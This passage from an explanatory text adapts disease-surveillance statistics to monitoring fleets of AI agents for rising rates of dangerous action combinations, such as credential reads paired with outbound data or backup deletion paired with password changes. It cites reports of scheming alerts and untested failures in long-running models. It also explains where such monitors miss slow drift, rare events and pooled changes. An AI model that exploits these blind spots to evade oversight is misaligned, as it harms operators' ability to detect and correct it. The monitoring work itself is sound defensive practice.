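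Sometimes the log lacks the information needed for a correction. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, describe a 2011 rise in German reports of *Campylobacter*, a gut infection. Reports probably rose because doctors were testing more patients during an outbreak of another gut infection. But the reporting system recorded only positive results, so nobody could adjust for the number of tests.

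A new model or a rewritten system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) is a different kind of cause because it changes the agent's disposition. However, the operator knows the date of the change and can plan a comparison around it.

### Comparing a pair with its parts

Suppose that, out of 10,000 sessions a day, 1% read a credentials file, 2% send data to an outside host, and neither action makes the other more likely. Both actions then occur in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of sessions, or 2 a day. If a busy season doubles both rates, both occur in 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 of sessions, or 8 a day. The pair is now four times as common, but a session that reads a credentials file is still no more likely than any other to send data out.

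To detect this, the monitor can compare the pair with the count that its parts predict. If a sessions contain one action, b contain the other and n is the total, the predicted count is

ab / n.

Statisticians call the observed count divided by this prediction the *lift*.

| Case | Read credentials | Send data out | Predicted both | Observed both | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
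| Both actions double | 200 | 400 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| The actions coincide more often | 100 | 200 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Most pairs of actions are not independent, so their normal lift is rarely 1. If 7,500 sessions a day read a file, 6,200 edit one and 6,000 do both, the normal lift is 1.29. The monitor should therefore compare a pair's lift with its own past lift. In the CUSUM test, it can do this by setting each day's expected count λ to the normal lift times ab/n. The step for detecting a fourfold rise is then 1.386x − 3λ, where x is the pair's count that day. If both actions double and the pair's count rises from 2 to 8 as expected, λ is also 8 and the step is −12.9. With λ fixed at 2, the step would be +5.1.

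This prediction can fail when the pair makes up most of one action's total. Suppose that only 3 sessions a day read a credentials file, and 2 of them also send data out. If 6 more sessions start to do both, the total for reading rises from 3 to 9, which raises the predicted count from 2 to 6.2. The observed 8 then looks almost normal. The solution is to predict from the sessions that contain only one of the two actions:

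expected count = k × (sessions with only the first × sessions with only the second) / (sessions with neither),

where k is a constant learned from normal days. The number of sessions that only read credentials is still 1, so the expected count stays at 2.

The same idea helps with larger combinations. With 100 action types, each pair belongs to 98 triples, so a real rise in one pair could trigger alarms for many of them. Predicting each triple from its three pairs, instead of from its three single actions, avoids most of these repeated alarms.

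A normal lift is a reason to investigate why both actions have become more common. It doesn't show that the 8 sessions are harmless, because any of them could still be leaking credentials.

### Comparing within customer groups

The mix of customers can also change. Suppose group A contains ordinary software companies and group B companies that deploy to the cloud, whose tasks more often need a credentials file. Group B then grows from 1,000 to 7,000 of the fleet's 10,000 daily sessions.

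| Group | Pair's rate | Sessions before | Pairs before | Sessions after | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 per 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| B | 11 per 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 7,000 | 7.7 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 2.0 | 10,000 | 8.0 |

Neither group's rate has changed, but the total has quadrupled. Comparing the pair's count with the counts of its single actions may not explain the increase. If both groups read credentials in 2% of sessions and send data out in 2%, the daily totals for the single actions stay at 200 each, and the pair count predicted from them stays at 4. The lift rises from 0.5 to 2, which looks like a change in the agents.

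The remedy is *stratification*, which means comparing each group's sessions with that group's own normal rate. The expected count for the day is each group's number of sessions that day times its normal rate, summed over all groups. After group B's growth, this is 3,000 × 0.0001 + 7,000 × 0.0011 = 8, so 8 observed sessions are no evidence of a shift. Hospital monitoring has a similar problem because patients differ in their risks. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which presents a test for that setting, warns that any major change in the mix of risk factors requires new control limits.

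A changing mix can also hide a real shift. If group B shrinks to 250 sessions a day while its rate quadruples, the expected total is about 2.1, almost the same as before. Within group B, however, the pair occurs 1.1 times a day, compared with fewer than 0.3 at the normal rate.

The groups should depend only on facts fixed before the session starts, such as the customer, the type of task requested or the hour. Suppose the operator instead groups sessions by whether they used the upload tool. If the agents start uploading far more often, the group with uploads grows, its expected count grows with it, and the adjustment removes the shift the monitor should report.

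Fine groups also contain few occurrences each. With 50 equal groups, the credentials pair would occur in each about once every 25 days. Adding up the expected counts across groups and testing the total avoids this problem but makes a shift in one small group harder to see.

When the expected count varies from day to day, a fixed alarm threshold gives a varying chance of false alarms. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends varying the threshold instead. The operator simulates normal behaviour and sets each day's threshold so that the chance of a false alarm, given none so far, stays constant.

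### Seasonal baselines and the Farrington method

Public health agencies have long needed baselines that follow the calendar, because many infections are seasonal. Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, described a method for weekly infection reports that became the usual choice in Europe. Salmon and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the fact that it doesn't need tuning for each disease, which would also be useful for a monitor with thousands of combinations. It works in four steps:

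1. Collect counts from comparable past periods. For a week in mid-June, the original version uses seven weeks centred on the same date in each of the past five years, which gives 35 counts.
2. Fit a trend to these counts, allowing their variance to be larger than a Poisson distribution predicts.
3. Reduce the weight of any past week that was far above the trend, since it was probably an outbreak, and fit the trend again.
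4. Predict this week's count from the trend, calculate an upper limit, and raise an alarm if the observed count is above it.

The third step matters because a past outbreak can hide a new one. Salmon and colleagues show this with a simpler method that uses only the previous seven periods. After an outbreak of *Salmonella* in 2011, the method's upper limit was so high that it would have missed a smaller outbreak. The same happens with the credentials pair. After daily counts of 2, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9 and 7, the average is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 3.3. The 95% limit is then 10.0, and another day with 8 sessions raises no alarm.

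Reducing the weights too much makes the limit too low, because it also removes ordinary variation. The original method reduced the weight of any count more than about one standard deviation above the trend. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) raised this threshold to about 2.6. A count 4 standard deviations above the trend then gets roughly a sixteenth of the normal weight. The improved version also uses all weeks of the past five years, adjusts for the season, and leaves out the latest 26 weeks. Without that gap, the early weeks of an outbreak would raise the baseline used to detect it.

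The formula for the upper limit also affects the rate of false alarms. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) gives an example with an expected count of 7.1. A limit three standard deviations above that count should produce false alarms in 0.135% of weeks if counts follow a normal curve, but the rate for Poisson counts is 0.681%, five times as high. One version of the improved method therefore calculates the limit from a distribution for counts.

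In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016), Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues tested the original method and two forms of the improved method on 959 diseases in England and Wales. To know when outbreaks occurred, they separated each disease's real counts into a baseline and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two together again. The original method raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. The two improved forms roughly halved the false alarms, to 0.76% and 0.87% of weeks, but detected slightly fewer outbreaks, 51% and 53%. None of the versions flags a disease with fewer than five cases in four weeks, so none would flag a combination of actions that occurs only once a week.

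Few agent fleets have five years of comparable logs, so the daily version by Simms and colleagues is a better model. It uses 42 days of data, from 15 to 56 days ago, and adjusts for the day of the week. For the customers who release software on Thursdays, this baseline contains six Thursdays with about 8 sessions each and six Mondays with about 1. Eight sessions are therefore normal on a Thursday but 4.4 standard deviations above normal on a Monday. With a flat baseline of 2 sessions a day, eight sessions would be 3.2 standard deviations above normal on either day.

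The two-week gap makes the predictions less accurate. In Simms and colleagues' data, where local authorities averaged 216 cases a day, the typical error was 39.7 cases a day for predictions one day ahead and 102.8 for predictions 14 days ahead. Simms and colleagues could not measure how many real increases the system caught, because nobody knew when all of them had occurred.

The Farrington method also tests each period separately, so several slightly high weeks in a row may not raise an alarm. A CUSUM can add up the evidence across weeks if the seasonal model supplies the expected counts. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) found that a CUSUM on the errors of such a model did significantly better than three simpler methods that use only recent data.

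### Learning baselines and frozen references

A baseline that keeps learning from recent sessions adapts to new customers and tools, but it also adapts to a slow change in the agents. In the earlier example of slow drift, the credentials pair rises from 2 sessions a day to 8 over eight months. If the baseline is always the previous month's average, the largest monthly rise is from 2 to 3, a factor of 1.5. The CUSUM designed for a fourfold rise will probably raise no alarm during that time because each monthly change is too small.

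A *frozen reference* is a baseline that stays fixed until someone decides to change it. With the reference frozen at 2 a day, the same CUSUM would probably raise an alarm in the fourth or fifth month. Slow changes are still harder to detect than sudden ones. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) simulated a failure rate that climbed steadily from 10 to 40 over 50 observations, and its method had more difficulty detecting this climb than a sudden jump.

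Freezing the reference is most useful when the operator knows which period was normal. *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Japanese health data, used no data from after December 2019 in its baseline. If the baseline had included 2020, the pandemic's effects would have counted as normal.

A frozen reference causes more false alarms as legitimate work changes. If new customers permanently double the pair's normal rate to 4 a day, a CUSUM with its reference frozen at 2 a day will raise a false alarm about every 34 days, instead of every 10,000 days or more.

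Updating the baseline only when recent data look normal is a possible compromise, but data with a small shift also look normal. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) tested such a rule. The rule squares each new observation's distance from the baseline, measured in standard deviations, and adds up the squares. It updates the baseline when the sum falls below 1.5 times the number of new observations, minus 50. Normal observations add about 1 each, so an update takes about 100 observations. If the average has shifted by half a standard deviation, each observation adds about 1.25 and the update takes about 200. In one simulation of a chart that checks each observation separately, more than 60% of charts updated on shifted data before raising an alarm.

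Some charts, however, detected shifts faster after updating on shifted data, probably because their original limits came from only 50 observations and were imprecise. A longer initial baseline would make the limits more precise, but updating on shifted data would still be risky.

Investigating alarms also keeps a learning baseline accurate, because someone who finds the cause can remove the affected data. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) simulated charts that started with 200 normal samples and then encountered occasional small shifts. The simplest chart flagged 2.8% of shifted samples and 0.27% of normal ones when operators could identify the cause of each alarm, compared with 1.7% and 0.44% when they could not. The effect on a CUSUM chart was smaller, with 13.0% of shifted samples flagged when operators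 could identify causes and 12.0% when they could not.

An operator can run both types of baseline. The learning baseline, with a two-week gap, is for daily alarms about sudden shifts, and the frozen reference is for a monthly review of slow changes. The operator updates the frozen reference only after someone has explained the difference.

### When the agent itself changes

To compare versions of an agent, the operator has to know which version ran each session. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends that security test reports include the agent's version, a fingerprint of its prompts and policies, and a list of its tools. The same fields belong in every session's log. The review also recommends comparing each new version's test results with stored results from earlier versions, and gives the example of blocking a release if unsafe actions rise by more than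 2 percentage points in any category of attack. Such tests are useful for attacks that often succeed, but a test with that limit would not catch the rise in the credentials pair, which is only 0.06 percentage points.

The simplest response to an update is to restart the baseline. This avoids judging the new version by the old one's behavior, but the new baseline takes time to become accurate. At 2 sessions a day, ten days of data give an estimate with a standard error of 22%, and reducing this to 10% takes 50 days.

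A better method is to run the old and new versions at the same time and send each incoming session to one of them at random, so that both get the same mix of customers, weekdays and tasks. If the sessions are split evenly and the new version has the higher rate, the pair will occur about once a day in the old version and 4 times a day in the new one. After four days, the expected counts are 4 and 16. If the versions behaved identically, the new one would have 16 or more of the 20 occurrences only 0.6% of the time. A more cautious trial that sends 5% of sessions to the new version would need about 15 days for similar evidence.

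The assignment has to be random. If the operator gives the new version to customer group B and leaves the old one with group A, the new version's rate will be 11 times higher even if the two behave identically. If the new version also comes with new tools, the operator can isolate the model's effect only by giving both versions the same tools.

When everyone must switch at once, the new baseline can borrow strength from the old one. The operator treats the old rate as if it came from a few days of the new version's own data. If the old rate of 2 a day counts as w days and the new version has produced x occurrences in d days, the estimated rate is

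(2w + x) / (w + d).

With w = 5, the estimate starts at 2 and stays there if the new version behaves like the old one. If the new version's rate is 8, the estimate reaches 5 after five days and 6.8 after twenty. *A semi-empirical Bayesian chart to monitor Weibull percentiles* (2013) similarly combines old knowledge with new data for factory monitoring, so that control limits are available from the first sample.

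The alarm rule should allow for the uncertainty in the borrowed rate. If the old rate counts as only five days of data, a newly updated agent would have eight or more sessions in a day by chance about once in 300 days, compared with once in 900 if the rate were known to be exactly 2 a day. A small edit to the prompt calls for a larger w than a new model does. The choice matters, and *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* likewise found that its results depended on the prior assumptions and the amount of baseline data.

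The main objection to restarting the baseline is that it can hide a shift that the update causes. If the new version reads credentials and sends data out in 8 sessions a day from its first day, 8 will become the normal rate in the restarted baseline. Borrowing strength only delays this, because the estimate still moves towards 8.

The objection is right that the baseline shouldn't be restarted without a comparison, but never restarting it is impractical. A new model may change hundreds of combinations for harmless reasons, and the old baseline would keep raising alarms about them. The operator should therefore compare the versions first and restart the baseline only for combinations whose changes someone has explained. Until then, the old baseline should keep raising alarms while the new one collects data. Salmon and colleagues suggest a similar overlap when a disease monitor gets a new model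 of normal counts.

For the credentials pair, the operator should keep the old rate as a fixed reference even after restarting the daily baseline. If the cause is harmless, the operator can reset the reference to the new rate. If nobody can find the cause, a rise from 2 to 8 on the day of an update is a reason to return to the old version while the investigation continues.

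## Rare combinations and sparse counts

The combinations that could do the most damage are often among the rarest, and counts carry the least information about rare ones. Chance alone typically moves the daily count of "reads a file and edits a file" by less than 1%, but it moves the count of the credentials pair by about 70%. A combination that occurs on average once every 50 days has a count of zero on 98% of days. If its rate quadruples, the count is still zero on 92% of days.

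Rarity, severity and novelty often go together, but they are separate properties, as these invented cases show.

| Combination | History | Rare | Severe | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens a spreadsheet and resizes an image | once a month for years | yes | no | no |
| opens a live database and deletes records | 50 times a day, as routine maintenance | no | yes | no |
| reads a calendar and sends an e-mail | 300 times since developers added a calendar tool this morning | no | no | yes |
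| deletes a backup and changes the administrator's password | never so far | yes | yes | yes, if it occurs |

The last combination, the "lockout pair", could leave a customer without data or access. A log shows how rare and how new a combination is, but people have to judge how severe it is.

### What a zero count shows

Suppose that 100,000 sessions, or ten days of traffic, contain no case of the lockout pair. If each session had a probability p of containing it, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p) raised to the power 100,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, the bound for n sessions is approximately

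3 / n,

which is 3 per 100,000 here. Ten days without a case are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3 a day, or about two a week. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, known as the *rule of three*, to surgeons who were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications at all.

Lowering the upper bound on the pair's rate to one in a million requires three million sessions without the pair, which take 300 days to collect. By then the operator has probably changed the model, so the early sessions no longer describe the current agents. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent and that the log records every occurrence of the pair. If missing records hide half of all pairs, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 per 100,000.

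OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, but no real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. For a zero count over ten million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of highest-level alerts. The bound on the rate of scheming itself would be ten times higher if the monitor caught only one case in ten.

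An operator who deliberately overestimates a monitor's false-alarm rate to be cautious will be too quick to dismiss its first alarm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a similar problem with a blood test that gave its first positive result, for Smith's newborn daughter, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The chance that she had it was about 2% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, but about 5% using the paper's best estimate of that rate.

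When a behaviour has never occurred, a model's probabilities can be more informative than counts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely the model is to show a behaviour on each of a set of test queries, then extrapolates to deployments with up to 1,000 times as many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 paraphrased queries, split at random. Estimates from 30% of the queries closely predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But a random split makes the two sets alike, and neither paper's result shows whether such forecasts hold when a new customer brings a different kind of task.

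### Three occurrences after none

Now suppose that the lockout pair occurs in three of the next 10,000 sessions. A test can check for a rise without estimating the normal rate. If the rate hasn't changed, each occurrence was equally likely to fall in any of the 110,000 sessions. The recent part holds 1/11 of them, so the chance that all three fall there is

(1/11)³ ≈ 0.00075.

In general, let k be the total number of occurrences, m the number in the recent part, and q the recent part's share of all sessions. The probability of m or more recent occurrences is

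Σ C(k, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i occurrences out of k. Statisticians call this the *exact conditional test*, because it takes the total k as given.

The length of the history matters as much as the counts. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, retell the example used to introduce the test in 1940. A buyer of clover seed finds three weed seeds in a sample, while an equally large sample taken before shipping had none. The counts are again 0 and 3, but the samples are the same size. If the rate of weed seeds had not changed, each seed had a 1/2 chance of being in the later sample, so the probability that all three were is 1/8. Counting equally large differences in either direction doubles this to 1/4.

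For the credentials pair, which occurred 20 times in ten days and 8 times on the next day, the test gives a probability of 0.0027. Three cases of a pair that had never occurred are therefore stronger evidence of a rise than eight cases of the credentials pair. The test also works for periods of different lengths. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000, and the standard function in R gives a probability of 0.042 for a difference in either direction.

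The usual shortcut is to divide the difference between the two rates by its estimated standard deviation and look up the result on a normal curve. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson give two ways to estimate that standard deviation, and the two estimates lead to opposite errors for the lockout pair.

| Method | Standard deviations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional test | not used | 0.00075 |
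| Normal curve, separate variance for each period | 1.73 | 0.042 |
| Normal curve, one variance for both periods | 5.48 | 0.00000002 |

With separate variances, the earlier period contributes nothing because its count is zero, so the result is 3/√3 = 1.73 whether the pair had been absent for ten days or ten years. With a single variance, the calculation uses the length of the history. On average, 0.27 of the three occurrences should fall in the recent part, with a standard deviation of 0.50, so three is 5.48 standard deviations above the average. But a normal curve with that average and standard deviation gives negative counts a probability of 29%, and its upper tail falls much faster than that of the true distribution.

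Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that the exact test raises fewer false alarms than the user allows, which makes it less likely to detect real changes. Their alternative calculates the p-value from the Poisson distributions of both counts, using an estimated common rate. This gives 0.088 instead of 0.25 for the weed seeds, and about 0.00034 instead of 0.00075 for the lockout pair. Their test can slightly exceed the allowed rate of false alarms, so the exact test is better where that limit must hold.

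Neither test is valid if the operator chooses the start of the recent period after seeing where the occurrences fall. Both also assume that occurrences are independent. If one customer's script produced all three lockout sessions, they count as one event, and the exact probability is 1/11. As with the CUSUM, an operator who tests thousands of combinations needs a stricter standard.

### Shrinking unreliable ratios

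An operator may also want to rank thousands of combinations by how much they have risen. Ranking by raw ratios would put the rarest combinations at the top, because the ratios are unstable at low counts. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has the same problem when it looks for side effects unusually common with one drug. DuMouchel proposed a solution in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), for a table with millions of drug and side-effect pairs, most with a count of 0 or 1.

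The method, *shrinkage*, pulls each ratio towards a typical value, and pulls harder when there are fewer data. In its simplest form, the observed count N follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λE, where E is the expected count and λ is the true ratio. Across all combinations, λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which has an average of α/β. After N occurrences, the estimate of λ is

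(α + N) / (β + E).

This ratio is calculated after adding α occurrences to the observed count and β to the expected count. The table uses α = β = 2. The lockout pair has no past rate, so its expected count is calculated from the rates of its two actions. If 20 of 10,000 daily sessions delete a backup and 50 change the administrator's password, both actions would occur together by chance in 20 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.1 sessions a day. Given the prior, the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding the value in the last column.

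| Case | Expected | Observed | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout pair, one day | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Lockout pair, one day | 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Credentials pair, one day | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Credentials pair, ten days | 20 | 80 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| A common pair, one day | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) reports that, for such rankings, a threshold on the lower limit alone worked better than thresholds on both the lower limit and the ratio.

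The operator can estimate α and β from the spread of ratios across all combinations on normal days. These values strongly affect the estimates for rare combinations. With α = β = 0.2, the estimate for a single lockout session rises from 1.4 to 4.0, while the ten-day estimate for the credentials pair rises only from 3.7 to 4.0. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a medical example with no bad reactions among 167 patients, where priors meant to be neutral gave upper limits on the reaction rate ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

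Shrinkage ranks three lockout sessions below eight credentials sessions, although the lockout sessions were more surprising under the exact test. The rankings differ because the prior, learned from thousands of mostly harmless combinations, gives a thirtyfold rise a low probability. But an agent that has found a new way to cause harm could produce a rise that large. Shrinkage is useful for ordering the many combinations that nobody has singled out, but whether someone reviews the lockout pair shouldn't depend on its shrinkage rank.

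### The time between occurrences

When most daily counts are zero, a monitor can measure the time between events instead. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) points out that this time is known as soon as the next event happens, whereas a daily count is not known until the end of the day.

*SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter on quality control, applies the idea to 2,193 births, 16 of which involved a dangerous lack of oxygen. A *G chart* plots the number of births between one such case and the next. Here, 518 births in a row without a case would signal an improvement. The chart is much worse at detecting deterioration, because its lower limit is three standard deviations below the average gap. The standard deviation of such gaps is always slightly larger than their average, so the limit is always below zero and no gap is short enough to cross it.

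A safety monitor needs a lower limit on the gap between occurrences of a rare combination, based on the probability of a gap that short. Suppose agents change a firewall rule and create a user account in the same session once in 50,000 sessions on average, or once every five days. The gaps then approximately follow an exponential distribution, and one in 1,000 is shorter than 50 sessions. An alarm set at that limit would produce a false alarm about once in 5,000 days. But if the rate quadrupled, only 0.4% of gaps would be that short, and the monitor would take about ten months on average to detect the change.

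Adding several gaps together works much better. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes the *T_r chart*, which measures the time until the r-th event. With r = 4, the monitor in this example would raise an alarm if four successive gaps totalled less than about 31,500 sessions. False alarms would still be about 5,000 days apart, but the average delay in detecting a fourfold rise would be about 20 days.

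A CUSUM updated after every session also combines information from successive gaps. To detect a fourfold rise in this pair, it adds 1.386 for each occurrence and subtracts 0.00006 for each session, so only gaps shorter than about 23,100 sessions raise the sum. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends default settings for baselines of around 1%, so an operator would have to choose new ones for a pair 500 times rarer.

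### What pooling hides

Pooling related combinations gives larger counts. Suppose ten pairs all involve changing a security setting and creating some form of access, and each occurs once in 50 days. Together they occur once every five days, so the four-gap chart would detect a fourfold rise across the whole group in about 20 days.

Pooling the counts of rare pairs hides most of the change if only one pair becomes more common. If ten pairs each occur 0.02 times a day, a tenfold rise in one of them takes the group from 0.2 to 0.38 occurrences a day, which is less than double. If another pair becomes rarer at the same time, the total may not change. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1999) raise a similar objection to grouping rare products in shop records in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports*, because the results no longer show what customers buy with each product.

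The evidence from drug safety also favours narrow categories. EMA notes that no formally defined group of side-effect terms has proved better for detection than the individual terms. It suggests combining terms when a person reporting a case couldn't reliably tell which one applies. For agents, two commands that upload the same file are good candidates for combining, but creating a user account and adding a login key are not. Exact counters use few enough resources to keep for both the group and its members.

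### Minimum frequencies for single actions

Programs that search for common combinations usually ignore any combination below a minimum frequency. A minimum low enough to include combinations with rare actions also lets in thousands of chance combinations of common actions. Liu and colleagues give each item its own minimum, and a combination has to meet only the lowest minimum among its items.

Suppose the minimum share of sessions is 10% for "read file" and "edit file", 1% for "send data to outside host" and 0.01% for "read credentials file". A combination needs to meet only the lowest minimum among its actions. The pair "read credentials file" and "send data to outside host" occurs in 0.02% of sessions, so it passes the 0.01% minimum and is kept. The pair "read file" and "edit file" must occur in at least 10% of sessions.

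When actions have separate minimums, a program can no longer safely discard a combination because a smaller combination within it is too rare. For example, "read file" and "send data to outside host" might occur together in 0.9% of sessions, just below their minimum of 1%. Adding "read credentials file" lowers the minimum to 0.01%, so the triple could qualify even though this pair does not. Liu and colleagues solve this by sorting actions from the lowest minimum to the highest and building each combination in that order. The program then reaches the triple through a pair that includes "read credentials file".

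One test of the method used 700 records from a real application in which some items were far more common than others. Each item's minimum was a quarter of its own frequency, but never below 1%. The program found 8.5% as many combinations as it did with a single minimum of 1%, and the user was satisfied with them. On artificial data with more even frequencies, the number of combinations fell less, to just under 61% in one test.

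A rule based on frequency gives a harmless rare action the same low minimum as a dangerous one. For safety, the operator should set the minimums by severity, which the method allows. A low minimum for one dangerous action can still admit thousands of pairs and triples, each of which must be tested for a rise.

### A short list of dangerous combinations

For the worst side effects, drug regulators use more than counts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of *designated medical events*, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. EMA's web page on *Signal management* describes the list as a safety net, and the agency's guideline recommends that assessors prioritize these events whatever the statistics show.

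A fleet operator can do the same with perhaps 20 combinations. Each combination gets a permanent, exact counter, so the counting floor can never remove it, and its severity determines when someone reviews it.

| Severity | Example | When someone reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | deletes a backup and changes the administrator's password | at every occurrence, starting with the first |
| Dangerous | reads a credentials file and sends data to an outside host | at a lower alarm threshold |
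| Not listed | reads a file and edits a file | at the ordinary alarm threshold |

First-occurrence review is practical because the combinations are rare. If the lockout pair occurs once a month, one person can read every such session in full. The reviewer checks the raw log to see who asked for the deletion and whether another backup exists. If the session was approved maintenance, the operator can exempt that script while keeping the pair on the list. Even the credentials pair, at 2 sessions a day, would take little time to review in full. Reading the sessions gives the operator direct evidence of harm, which no statistical test on two occurrences could provide.

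Lowering the threshold speeds up detection of small shifts more than large ones. If the operator lowers the CUSUM threshold for the credentials pair so that the guaranteed average run length falls from 10,000 days to 1,000, the CUSUM detects a rise to 8 a day less than half a day sooner, but the CUSUM designed for a doubling detects a rise to 4 a day about three days sooner. With the same 1,000-day guarantee for each of the 20 listed combinations, false alarms across all of them would average at most one every 50 days.

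The list of dangerous actions has to stay short and specific. EMA warns that prioritizing every report of a death may produce many false signals, because patients also die of other causes. "Deletes a file" would be a similarly poor entry, since agents routinely delete temporary files.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A list catches only what someone foresaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model failed during an internal trial in ways that the existing tests had not covered, and that the company paused access. A list written before that trial could have had the same gaps.

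An operator can foresee dangerous actions more easily than every dangerous combination of actions. If the operator marks ten of 100 action types as dangerous, 945 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain at least one of the ten. Many of those pairs will already be in the log, and a reviewer can check each of the others when it first occurs. This would catch an unexpected use of a credentials file even if nobody had predicted which action would be paired with it.

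A list can also be extended over time. After its trial, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. The company reports that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. EMA likewise recommends reviewing its list periodically in light of experience.

Harm from a combination of ordinary actions remains the hardest case. If nobody has listed the combination, only the general monitor can detect it, and only after several occurrences. The list and the general monitor cover different dangers, but both can miss an unforeseen harm that happens only once.

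## False alarms when thousands of combinations are watched

A test that rarely raises a false alarm for one combination raises many when a monitor applies it to thousands. With 100 action types there are 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair every hour takes 118,800 tests a day. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.001, the monitor will raise up to 119 false alarms a day on average, even if no agent's behaviour has changed. The actual average is somewhat lower because counts are whole numbers, so few tests can have a false-alarm probability of exactly 0.001.

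To bring this down to one false alarm a month, the operator has to account for 30 × 118,800 = 3,564,000 tests. The false-alarm probability of each test can therefore be no more than 2.8 in ten million.

### What a strict threshold does to detection

Suppose each hourly test uses a pair's count over the last 24 hours. The credentials pair normally averages 2 sessions in that time, and the table shows how many sessions would trigger an alarm at each level of strictness.

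| Permitted probability per test | Sessions needed | Chance of that many at 8 a day | Chance at 4 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 2.8 in ten million | 13 | 6.4% | 0.03% |

The strict test misses the fourfold rise on most days, and it would hardly ever notice a doubling.

Most of this loss comes from judging each day's count on its own. A CUSUM loses much less because it adds up evidence over several days. To keep false alarms to one a month across 4,950 pairs, each pair can average only one every 148,500 days, which raises the CUSUM's alarm threshold from 9.21 to ln(148,500) = 11.9. The average time to detect a rise to 8 a day then increases from about 2.5 days to about 3. For the CUSUM designed for a doubling, the average time to detect a rise to 4 a day increases from about 12 days to between 15 and 16. These increases are small because the delay grows only with the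 logarithm of the average time between false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews this result.

### Dividing the error equally

The *Bonferroni correction* gives each of m tests an equal share, α/m, of a permitted error probability α. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of any false alarm, known as the *family-wise error rate*, stays at or below α no matter how the tests depend on one another.

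An average of one false alarm a month would still leave about a 63% chance of at least one in any month if the tests were independent. To reduce that chance to 5%, each test's false-alarm probability has to be 1.4 in 100 million. The credentials pair then needs 15 sessions in 24 hours to raise an alarm, and if it averages 8 a day, it reaches 15 only 1.7% of the time.

The correction also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a monitor runs indefinitely. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual extension, *alpha-spending*, which gives successive tests ever smaller significance levels that add up to no more than α. After enough tests, the levels are so small that almost nothing can raise an alarm. Starting again with the full α each month avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only one month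 at a time.

### Leaving out combinations too rare to test

Most of the 161,700 possible triples are so rare that no test could find a significant rise in them. Tarone's correction leaves these out of the number it divides α by. An exact conditional test can compare one recent day with the ten days before it. If a triple has occurred k times in the eleven days, its *p-value* (the probability of a rise at least as large as the one observed if the rate has not changed) is lowest when all k occurrences fell on the last day, and is then (1/11)ᵏ. With k = 3 the lowest possible p-value is 0.00075, so the triple can't cause a false alarm at any stricter significance level.

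*Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the equivalent minimum for Fisher's exact test, C(n₁, k)/C(N, k), where n₁ would be the number of recent sessions and N the total number of sessions. For this fleet, the two formulas give almost the same values.

The table uses invented numbers of triples and α = 0.05.

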